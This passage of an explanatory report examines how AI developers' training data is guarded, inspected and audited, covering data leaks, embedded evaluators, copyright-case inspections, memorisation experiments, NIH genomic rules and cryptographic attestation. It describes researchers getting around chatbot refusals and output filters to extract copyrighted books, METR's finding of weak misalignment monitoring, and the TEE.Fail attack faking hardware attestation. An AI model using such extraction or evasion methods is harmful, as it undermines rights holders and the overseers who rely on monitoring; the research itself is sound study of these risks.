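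In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, which included secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company. Requirements 3.1.1 and 3.5.2, on authorised users and checking identities, fully cover this failure. An outside scan can also detect this kind of failure, so the government scanning of contractors' networks that Beavers proposes would have been useful here.

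A third case fits the standard less well. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Users had pressed a "share" button, and many did not realise that this put the conversation on a public page that search engines could find. Under requirement 3.1.22, an organisation must control what it posts on public systems, and in an enclave a designated person would review the material first. But the Grok users published their own conversations, using a feature that worked as designed but did not clearly warn them. The standard does not require such a warning.

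Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The alleged review did not involve a break-in. If the allegation is true, every reviewer could have used an approved account and a second login factor, with all activity logged, and no enclave requirement would have addressed the missing consent.

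We cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many stores of training data exist or how many have leaked unnoticed. The cases became public because a gang advertised its theft, documents reached reporters, and researchers went looking for exposures, none of which has much to do with how common such failures are. Meta's lapse shows that one of the richest AI developers can get a basic access control wrong. Government auditors found similarly basic failures at research contractors that had promised to meet the standard, so the lapse is not good evidence that developers do worse than universities. However, no routine inspection uncovered any of the exposures.

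### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

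OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot refuse them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

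METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published a few days after Anthropic's announcement, shows how access to unpublished evidence can help an outside reviewer. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have stopped them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

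None of this amounts to an inspection of training data. The review covered how models behave and the safeguards around them. The four organisations at OpenAI specialise in testing models or studying how they work internally, so checking who can open a store of user conversations would be outside their usual work. None is known to have had a remit that included custody of training data. METR's staff at Anthropic might come across a badly guarded dataset, as any employee might, but that is different from being assigned to look for one.

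### Lawyers in OpenAI's training data

The closest thing to a real test of outside inspection came from copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. Authors sued in California, and the New York Times and other newspapers sued in New York, all alleging that OpenAI had trained models on their work without permission. Their lawyers needed to inspect the training data to prove this, but OpenAI regarded the data as a trade secret.

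In the authors' case, the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol in September 2024. OpenAI would put the training data on a secured computer without internet access in a room at its San Francisco office. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data there after showing identification, signing a visitors' log and accepting a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes on paper or on a separate machine that OpenAI provided, but could not copy training data into the notes.

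The professor with the alloy measurements would have found most of this arrangement familiar. It shows that a frontier developer can let adversaries examine its training data without giving them a copy, which removes one common objection to inspection. However, the lawyers were inspecting the data's contents to learn whether particular books were included, which is a question about lawful origin. They had no reason to examine who else at OpenAI could open the files.

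The newspapers' inspection went less smoothly. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one) to search the datasets for their articles. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and some of the file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone and had to redo much of the work.

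The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. Either way, OpenAI was administering the computer its inspectors used. The enclave rule on separating duties should apply here too, so that the inspectors or a neutral party control the machine that holds the inspectors' results.

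Inspectors also cannot examine data that no longer exist. OpenAI deleted two early datasets of books in 2022, and the authors suspected that it did so because the books came from a pirate library. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Such messages may explain why a company deleted a dataset, but they are a poor substitute for records kept at the time of what the dataset contained and who used it.

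The later disputes were about users' data. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted, because they might show the chatbot reproducing newspaper articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises. It said that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open the preserved conversations. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September.

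The newspapers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

If OpenAI selected the relevant conversations, the newspapers would have to trust its searches, which an inspection is supposed to make unnecessary. But people had typed private matters into ChatGPT without expecting a newspaper's experts to read them, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Inspections of training data would repeatedly run into the same problem, because checking how a company treats sensitive data can mean keeping the data longer and showing them to more people. The problem is smaller for questions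 of custody, most of which inspectors can answer from access logs and lists of accounts without opening a conversation.

### What an auditor has to take on trust

Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to arrange inspections. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system in which independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. One of the four kinds of risk they want audited is information security, including the theft of user data. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much confidence an audit can justify.

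| Level | Access to training data and records | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about its training processes | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Subsets of the data, and samples of training logs | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
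| AAL-3 | The data, with detailed logs that have cryptographic proof of origin | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The data, with tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | That no one has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

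An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditor can test the model but would have to take the company's word for how it stored the data. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, such as internal records and interviews with staff in several departments. They might catch carelessness like that at Meta if they happened to sample the data store involved, but they could still miss a hidden system or a well-planned fraud.

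Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call the top two levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", although elsewhere they describe AAL-3 as very difficult and only AAL-4 as infeasible today. One technical obstacle at AAL-3 is that an auditor must rule out secret training runs, which requires a reliable account of how the company has used its computing power. Such accounts are hard to produce. AAL-4 requires chips that can prove what they are running, logging software that has been mathematically proved correct, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested one system designed to let an auditor and a developer work together without exposing their secrets to each other, but only on small models that were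 not in commercial use.

The organisational obstacles may be just as hard to overcome. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and are paid by someone other than the developer. AAL-4 adds separate teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers and, probably, government enforcement. In January 2026 the paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but it called both dates uncertain.

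A third-party CMMC assessment is closest to AAL-2, because the assessor gathers evidence directly but still relies on the university's inventory. It goes further in one respect, because the assessor must reach a finding on all 320 objectives, while an AAL-2 auditor samples. METR's presence at Anthropic looks more like AAL-3 in its closeness to the company, but METR cannot examine whatever it chooses.

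Brundage and colleagues also warn of a mistake that both kinds of inspector could make, which is to judge a whole company by an audit of its public product. The company may protect that product well and leave its training infrastructure or internal file stores comparatively exposed. They want auditors to look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. An auditor who kept to those three would still need to ask which outside firms held copies of the data, or would miss a case like Mercor's.

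### How these inspectors compare with a CMMC assessor

| | CMMC third-party assessor | Embedded evaluator | Opposing lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The contractor | Varies; METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for evaluations | Each side pays its own |
| Who sets the scope | The contractor, within the regulation's rules | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | The two sides, with a judge to settle disputes |
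| What standard they use | NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The developer's claims and the evaluator's own judgement | Relevance to the legal claim |
| Who can publish | The assessor cannot; the contractor may announce its result | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Either side, within the court's confidentiality orders |
| What follows a failure | No certificate, and possible loss of contracts | Criticism in public | Court orders, penalties or damages |

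The assessor is the least financially independent. A university chooses and pays its assessment firm, so a firm known for being strict may lose business. Accreditation reduces the temptation to be lenient but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI auditing. They want developers to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and they want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

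The assessor has the better standard, at least for questions of custody. Two assessors who test whether a former employee's account still works should get the same answer. METR had to judge whether a company's argument about its models was convincing, and competent people can disagree about that. The enclave requirements already contain tests for most of what an outsider wants to know about stored training data. Questions about consent and lawful origin would need a different standard, and of the three inspectors, only the courts have tried to answer them.

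Embedded evaluators can publish worrying findings, which CMMC assessors cannot. METR, for example, told the public that it found Anthropic's report inadequate and explained why. It might be useful to have an evaluator like METR inspect AI developers using the CMMC assessor's checklist and publish the results, redacting details that would help an attacker.

The consequences for mishandling data would still have to come from somewhere else. An evaluator who discovered that every employee at a company could read its users' conversations could report it, and the company could then fix the problem or wait for the attention to pass. An assessor who found the same problem could refuse the certificate, but even that carries less weight since the July suspension. Only the court could compel OpenAI to open its data to people it wanted to keep out, and that took a lawsuit by some of the country's largest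 publishers.

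## Experiments on whether trained models leak controlled data

The newspapers' lawyers searched OpenAI's stored files for their articles, but the models may also have contained some of the text. An enclave's controls are designed on the assumption that data stay inside unless someone takes them out. Training can undermine that assumption, because the weights may contain some of the data and developers usually want to use the weights elsewhere.

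### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its clinic notes, one of which begins "The patient, a retired bus driver, came in on 4 March with". If someone types those words and the model continues with the patient's real symptoms and diagnosis, they have extracted training data. Memorisation is broader than extraction. A model has memorised the note if anyone could reconstruct it from the weights by any means, even if no prompt has yet produced it.

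Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. For example, a tester might already have some of a bus driver's data and want to know whether a hospital used them to train a model. If the hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, a positive result reveals that the driver has HIV.

The standard extraction test takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match is very unlikely by chance, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent probability would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports the result for a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. One of Meta's first Llama models had a 35 per cent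 chance of continuing the passage word for word, so an attacker would need about three attempts on average.

Early studies mostly reported average extraction rates, which were low. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known exception from 2023, when researchers used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT produce passages of its training data. The 2025 and 2026 experiments instead measured how much of a particular book a model had memorised.

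### Books in open and commercial models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and some by authors suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and counted a passage as extractable if the model would continue it exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts.

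Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The researchers got the model to produce a near-perfect copy of that whole Harry Potter book from just the first few words of its first chapter. The table shows how much of two books each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at least once in 100 attempts.

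| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The researchers also tested a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and tested the Llama models on books published after their training had ended. Memorisation should have been impossible in both cases, and the researchers could extract only copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a model has memorised a text. Longer prompts revealed memorised passages that shorter ones had missed, so a negative result is weaker evidence that a model has not memorised a text.

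Even if a model memorises little of its training data on average, it may still memorise some patients' records. However, models probably memorise popular books because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, whereas a medical record may appear only once in a training set and so is probably less likely to be memorised. Hospital notes are more of a concern, since doctors often copy paragraphs from one visit's note into the next.

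Commercial chatbots have safeguards that the downloadable models lack. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 by supplying the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, 76.8 per cent from Gemini, 70.3 per cent from Grok and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

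Most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of a book. All four models are now old, and newer ones may leak less. But when the researchers checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems. The safeguards evidently reduced leakage but did not reliably stop it.

Researchers can test whether a model reproduces books because they have the originals. Someone who gets a plausible medical record from a chatbot usually cannot tell whether it is real or invented, which makes leaked records harder to exploit but also leaks harder to prove. An inspector with access to the training data could check the record against it directly.

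### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They measured how much the models could memorise using random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can reproduce them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, or 450,000 patient summaries of a kilobyte each.

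That figure is an upper limit and does not predict how much a model will retain from ordinary training. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full. As datasets grow beyond that point, models memorise less of any one example and rely more on general patterns.

This suggests that a small, specialised dataset may be riskier than a huge one. A frontier developer's corpus is much larger than its model's capacity, so the model can retain only a fraction of it. But if a university team trains a billion-parameter model on the records of 5,000 patients, at 10 kilobytes each, the dataset is 50 megabytes, and by this estimate the model could hold nine times as much.

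Other experiments give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise an existing model. One adapter stored about two bits per parameter. On several other models, measured memorization was zero for the largest datasets because the adapters did not learn any sequence well enough to count in the training time allowed.

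A regulator should not write any of these numbers into a rule. But the adapter result matters for researchers who think they can avoid leaking data by sharing only an adapter. At two bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, which is more than enough for a few hundred patients' diagnoses.

### Testing whether one record was used

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original membership inference test, which uses "shadow models" that imitate the target. The tester trains some shadow models with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the target's behaviour resembles. The method works less well on large language models because their training includes each example only a few times among a great many others.

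Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest membership inference attacks on models with 10 million to one billion parameters, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a record from the training set as more likely to be in it than a record from outside, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

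An outsider would often be wrong about whether a given patient's record was in a large model's training data. This helps protect the patient's privacy, though a few unusual records may be easier to identify than the average suggests. It also makes it hard for an auditor to confirm that a developer left out a record it had promised not to use. Newer tests combine weak signals from many records to infer whether the developer used a whole dataset, which is often what a data supplier wants to know. Reliable records of the training run would still be better evidence than either kind of test.

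None of these experiments used human genomes or clinical notes, and their results may not apply to such data. People share most of their DNA, so a model that generates a typical stretch of human sequence has not necessarily memorised anyone's. Researchers would need to look for rare variants, or unusual combinations of variants, and run the same test on people who were not in the training data.

### What reduces leakage, and what it costs

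Removing duplicates from the training set is the cheapest precaution, and developers already do it for other reasons. It reduces the repetition that probably explains much of the memorisation of popular books. But it is hard to do thoroughly, because software may miss quotations or summaries that don't closely match the original record. It also does not remove records that appear only once.

Output filters check a chatbot's answers and block those that reproduce protected text. They also block some legitimate answers, such as a long quotation from a book that is out of copyright. Ahmed and colleagues found that they could sometimes avoid filters by requesting shorter passages. Filters protect only the service that runs them, so they don't stop someone who runs stolen or published weights elsewhere.

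With differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one example can alter the weights during training and adds random noise to each update. The finished model then depends very little on whether that example was present. In the simplest version, including the example can make any particular outcome at most e^ε times as likely, where the developer chooses ε (epsilon). Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bus driver's note was in the training set. Studying the model could make the attacker at most about 52 per cent sure if ε is 0.1, and at most 88 per cent sure if ε is 2.

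The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If it covers single clinic notes with an ε of 0.1, the effective ε for a patient with 40 notes is 4, and the attacker could become 98 per cent sure. A hospital would therefore want the guarantee to cover each patient rather than each note, which generally requires more noise.

Google used the method to train an entire model in *VaultGemma* (2025), with the same data mixture as its ordinary Gemma 2 models. VaultGemma has one billion parameters and was the largest openly released model trained this way, but Llama 3.1 70B, from the book experiments, is 70 times as large. The VaultGemma team also warned against using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a trained model. Calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security, because the data from the first stage of training remain exposed.

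Noise makes a model less accurate, and the developer can recover only some of the loss with more data and computing power. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about another drawback, a tendency to invent facts. Some problem of this kind seems hard to avoid, because a method that prevents a model from learning one patient's diagnosis will also make it harder for the model to learn a true fact that appears in only one document. This may be acceptable for a model that finds patterns across thousands of genomes, but less so for a general chatbot.

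### NIH's pause on sharing genomic models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps individual-level genomic data in controlled-access repositories, and researchers need its approval to use them. Since 25 January 2025, NIH has required new and renewing users to attest that the systems holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, a briefing for research institutions. Researchers outside the United States who cannot attest to that standard may use ISO 27001 instead. COGR warned that the costs would be substantial, especially for institutions without an enclave.

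NIH checks much less than the Department of Defense. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*, a set of answers from NIH webinars, explains that the data are not CUI and that NIH does not plan to require CMMC certification. An institution assesses itself and can attest even if some controls are missing, as long as it has a plan to add them "without unreasonable delay". Unlike CMMC, which allows 180 days, NIH sets no fixed deadline, and it does not ask to see the plan.

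Two months later, on 28 March 2025, NIH issued a notice titled *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. It classed generative models trained on controlled-access data, and their parameters, as data derivatives. Researchers could still train such models if NIH had approved that use, but they could share them only with collaborators who were also approved users, and could not keep them after the project closed. To keep using a model, they could apply to renew an expiring project. NIH also reminded researchers not to paste controlled data into public chatbots.

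In May, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) called these restrictions a temporary pause. NIH was worried that models might memorise the data and leak it, which could happen through membership inference, among other ways. It asked for advice on how serious the risks were and which privacy technologies might reduce them. It listed five works as examples of the research, three about language models and two surveys of privacy techniques in medicine. NIH therefore imposed the pause as a precaution, without citing a demonstrated leak from a genomic model.

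The comment period closed in July 2025, and NIH has since published the comments. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy for data about human research participants. Eleven types of data would normally need controlled access, including genomes, personal health data and images of the face or head. Repositories outside NIH's own system would have to review requests, confirm requesters' identities and use a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent". But the draft's requirements include no rule for generative models, so it does not answer the question NIH asked in May.

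The draft attracted 142 comments, published in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*. The first two came from University of California researchers who objected to the security standard. Lucina Uddin wrote that scientists with fewer resources could not easily meet it. Susan Tapert, who leads several large NIH-funded studies, argued that NIST had written it for information that could matter to national security, whereas most NIH datasets no longer identify anyone. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) also advised NIH to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with fewer resources.

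These objections are reasonable on cost but less convincing on risk. Removing the name from a genome does not make it anonymous, as it might for a survey, because someone with another sample of the person's DNA can match the two.

NIH's next set of rules, *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (April 2026), still controls derivatives. It covers people who use the data to build tools and infrastructure for the repositories. They may not sell data derivatives or share them outside the approved project, and must destroy them when the project closes. They must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days, and NIH may investigate. The terms give partly filled-in genomes and lists of genetic variants as examples of derivatives, but do not mention models.

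NIH has not announced a final version of the December draft, and the pause on models still appears to be in force. In October, NIH (2026) announced that it was working with the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to prepare biomedical data for training predictive AI models. This work will make it harder for NIH to keep delaying the missing guidance.

### Whether every model should count as controlled data

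NIH's rule could block useful research. Other scientists need access to a model to check its results, and hospitals need access to use it to help patients. If a research team must delete its model when its project ends, someone may later have to apply for the same data and pay to train the model again. The rule also treats all generative models alike, although a model trained on 100,000 genomes with strong differential privacy is much less likely to reveal a participant than one trained repeatedly on 200 genomes.

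One reply to the objection about replication is that researchers can work where the data already are. AMIA urges NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. If outside scientists could log in and test the model there, they could check the results without receiving the weights. This would answer much of the objection, but it would not help a hospital that wants to run the model on its own patients' data.

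NIH could instead release models that pass a leakage test. Extraction tests can reveal leaks, but passing one does not prove that a model won't leak, since a cleverer prompt may succeed later. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker's method, but only if the developer trained the model correctly, which an outsider would also have to check. A workable rule might allow release only if the training gave each participant a strong differential privacy guarantee and an independent team with access to the original data had tried and failed to extract any of it.

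Whether a model has memorised its training data also matters in copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues report a German court ruling, then under appeal, that a song-rights society's works memorised in OpenAI's model could be infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts could in principle order a company to destroy an infringing model, as they have with bootleg DVDs. In such cases the claimant has to show that the model contains a particular work. NIH does not need equivalent proof for genomes, because its rule depends only on what data went into the training.

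A rule based on origin is less precise but easier to check, because an inspector needs a reliable record of which datasets the team used and does not have to judge how much a model has memorized. For a small number of dangerous or very private datasets, the rule seems worth some lost research, at least until the tests improve. Applying it to all personal data would be excessive, because almost every large model was trained on web pages that mention people.

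Even NIH may have trouble enforcing it. A university could copy a model to a departmental server before the project closed, and NIH would normally have only the researcher's word that no copy remained. In the December draft, NIH cites a recommendation from Congress's audit office that the agency proactively monitor whether researchers protect genomic data. So universities have not solved this problem ahead of AI developers.

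### The same rule for a commercial model

Suppose a company adds controlled-access genomes to the training data of a chatbot with 100 million users, and all of NIH's rules for researchers and developers apply to it.

| Rule | A university's genomic model | The company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Protect derivatives under NIST SP 800-171 | One enclave holds the weights | Every data centre that runs the chatbot must comply |
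| Share only with approved users | Named collaborators may use it | The company may not publish the weights, and perhaps may not offer the service |
| Do not sell derivatives | Little effect | The company may not sell the weights, and perhaps may not charge for access |
| Destroy derivatives when the project closes | The team deletes one model and its backups | The company withdraws the chatbot and deletes every copy, probably including customised versions |

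NIH's notice prohibits sharing "the model, including model parameters" but does not specify whether answering questions with the model counts as sharing. A company that sells access to a model could argue that its customers receive only answers, not the weights. But NIH is concerned about leakage, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost an entire book from a model through this kind of service.

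NIH already allows one service of this type. An imputation server fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing that data with a panel of more complete genomes, which may come from controlled data. Users of the server for TOPMed, a large NIH genome programme, upload their own data and receive encrypted results, but never see the panel. The server deletes the data after seven days and has defences against known attacks. In its December draft, NIH asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers themselves under similar security conditions. However, NIH or another federal agency would have to fund or operate each one, so an ordinary commercial service would not qualify.

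A chatbot is also much harder to contain than an imputation server, which accepts one kind of input and returns one kind of result. Chatbot users can ask anything, in any wording, as many times as they can afford, so testing a few thousand prompts before launch would not cover what 100 million people might try.

Under these rules, a sensible company would keep controlled data out of its general-purpose model. It could train a separate model for approved researchers, or keep the genomes in a database that the chatbot searches only for users with permission. Enclave controls still work with the database, because the company can log each search, close an account and delete a record without retraining the model. The company would lose whatever the chatbot might have learned from training on the genomes, but an inspector would know where the genomes are stored.

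## Technical methods for proving what data was stored, accessed and used

A company that keeps genomes in a searchable database can show an inspector a log of every search, but its own staff run the system that writes the log. An engineer who copied the genomes could delete the log entry. University enclaves have the same weakness because university employees protect the logs. Hashes from a third-party assessment reveal only changes made after the assessment.

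Cryptography and special hardware can make such records harder to fake. A developer can cryptographically commit to its data and logs so that later changes can be detected, or run its software on chips that sign statements about that software. It can also let an outsider repeat parts of the training.

### Commitments and append-only logs

A hash is a short string, typically 32 bytes long, computed from a file's contents. Altering the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash. A developer that gives an inspector the hash of a dataset therefore cannot later pass off another dataset as the original.

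A Merkle tree lets a developer prove that a record belongs to a dataset without handing over the whole dataset, which it would have to do if it had hashed the corpus as one file. The developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is included, it reveals the record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a billion records, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The developer should also add a random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who saw the hash of a patient's name and diagnosis could try every likely diagnosis until one matched.

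An access log keeps growing, so the system chains its entries by hashing each new one along with the previous hash. A simplified version uses a two-digit code instead of a hash. It multiplies the previous code by three, adds the number of files the employee opened, and keeps the last two digits. The chain below starts from 10.

| Entry | Files opened | Original code | Code if someone changes entry 2 to 2 files | Code if someone deletes entry 2 |
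|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 66 | 28 | (deleted) |
| 3 | 7 | 05 | 91 | 33 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 88 | 14 |

Suppose the developer sends the inspector the last code, 30, as soon as it makes the fourth entry. If an employee later changes the second entry, the log ends in 88, and if the employee deletes that entry, the log ends in 14. The employee can recalculate the later codes so that the log looks consistent, but cannot change the 30 in the inspector's files. The toy code is easy to cheat because 140 files would give the same result as 40. A real hash also covers the name, time and filename, and has far too many possible values for anyone to find a match by trial and error.

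The protection starts only when the code leaves the company. If the inspector receives it once a month, the company has up to a month to rewrite recent entries. A more serious problem is that some access may never be logged, for example if an administrator copies the disk directly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for checking outsourced training, makes this point about the measurements a training company reports. Sealing them prevents later edits but "does not make submitted telemetry truthful".

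Commitments also have to track changes to the data. Removing one duplicate from a raw corpus changes its root hash, so the processed training set will not match the original commitment. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against secret tampering, recommend that developers log every filter and transformation they apply. They also suggest drives that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people before anyone changes a dataset, and periodic re-hashing. They warn that many of these security measures slow down researchers, and that saving a full snapshot at every training step would probably take too much storage.

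In Xia and colleagues' tests, hashing added less than 1 per cent to the time for each training step. A chained log with hourly codes sent to an outsider looks like the easiest of these methods to adopt for a store of sensitive data, and it would fix a weakness worth one point in CMMC scoring.

### What a chip can sign

A developer could stop staff from bypassing the logging software by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's administrator. Running sensitive work this way is called confidential computing. Engineers often call the protected environment an enclave, the same word universities use for a whole system of accounts, machines and rules.

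Hardware attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's H100 chips start from keys fused into the hardware at manufacture. The rest of the process is broadly similar across chips:

1. The chip hashes the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
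4. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software.

If both checks succeed, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded the approved software. Someone still has to read that software and decide whether it does what the developer promised. The basic report also does not identify the data that the software read later, unless the software hashes the data and adds the hash to a signed record.

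*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. A monitor inside the protected environment checks each action against a list of permissions, blocks anything not on the list and adds its decision to a hash chain. Several regulators can check the signed evidence without trusting each other or the developer. The attestations added less than 1 per cent to running time. KNOX does not cover training data, but a data store could work similarly if the program that decrypts a file also wrote the log entry, so that nobody could open a file through that program without leaving a record.

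Training a whole model this way adds more overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training with and without the protection on a machine with eight B200 chips. A model with 41 billion parameters and one with about 43 billion, which uses only some of them at a time, trained 10 to 13 per cent more slowly with the protection. The slowdown on the first model was 24 per cent with a lower-precision number format. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but testing with and without the protection on the same machine is a sensible design.

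An earlier academic study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found much larger slowdowns. With four chips, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small language model. Sending data between chips in larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about three times. Most of the slowdown in both studies came from encrypting traffic between chips, so the later study's newer hardware and different way of dividing the work probably explain much of the gap. Neither result predicts the slowdown for a frontier training run, which spans many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, but they note that confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a network card and a chip's memory.

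### What physical access can undo

Confidential computing protects cloud customers' data from the cloud company's administrators, who might try to look at it. Verification is a harder case because the developer under inspection may own the machine or have free access to the building where it is kept.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on TEE.Fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic using a device built from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000. The memory is encrypted, but Intel and AMD chips always encrypt the same data at the same location the same way, and the resulting patterns reveal secrets. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With those keys, they could run AI workloads outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. SC Media reports that neither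 Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

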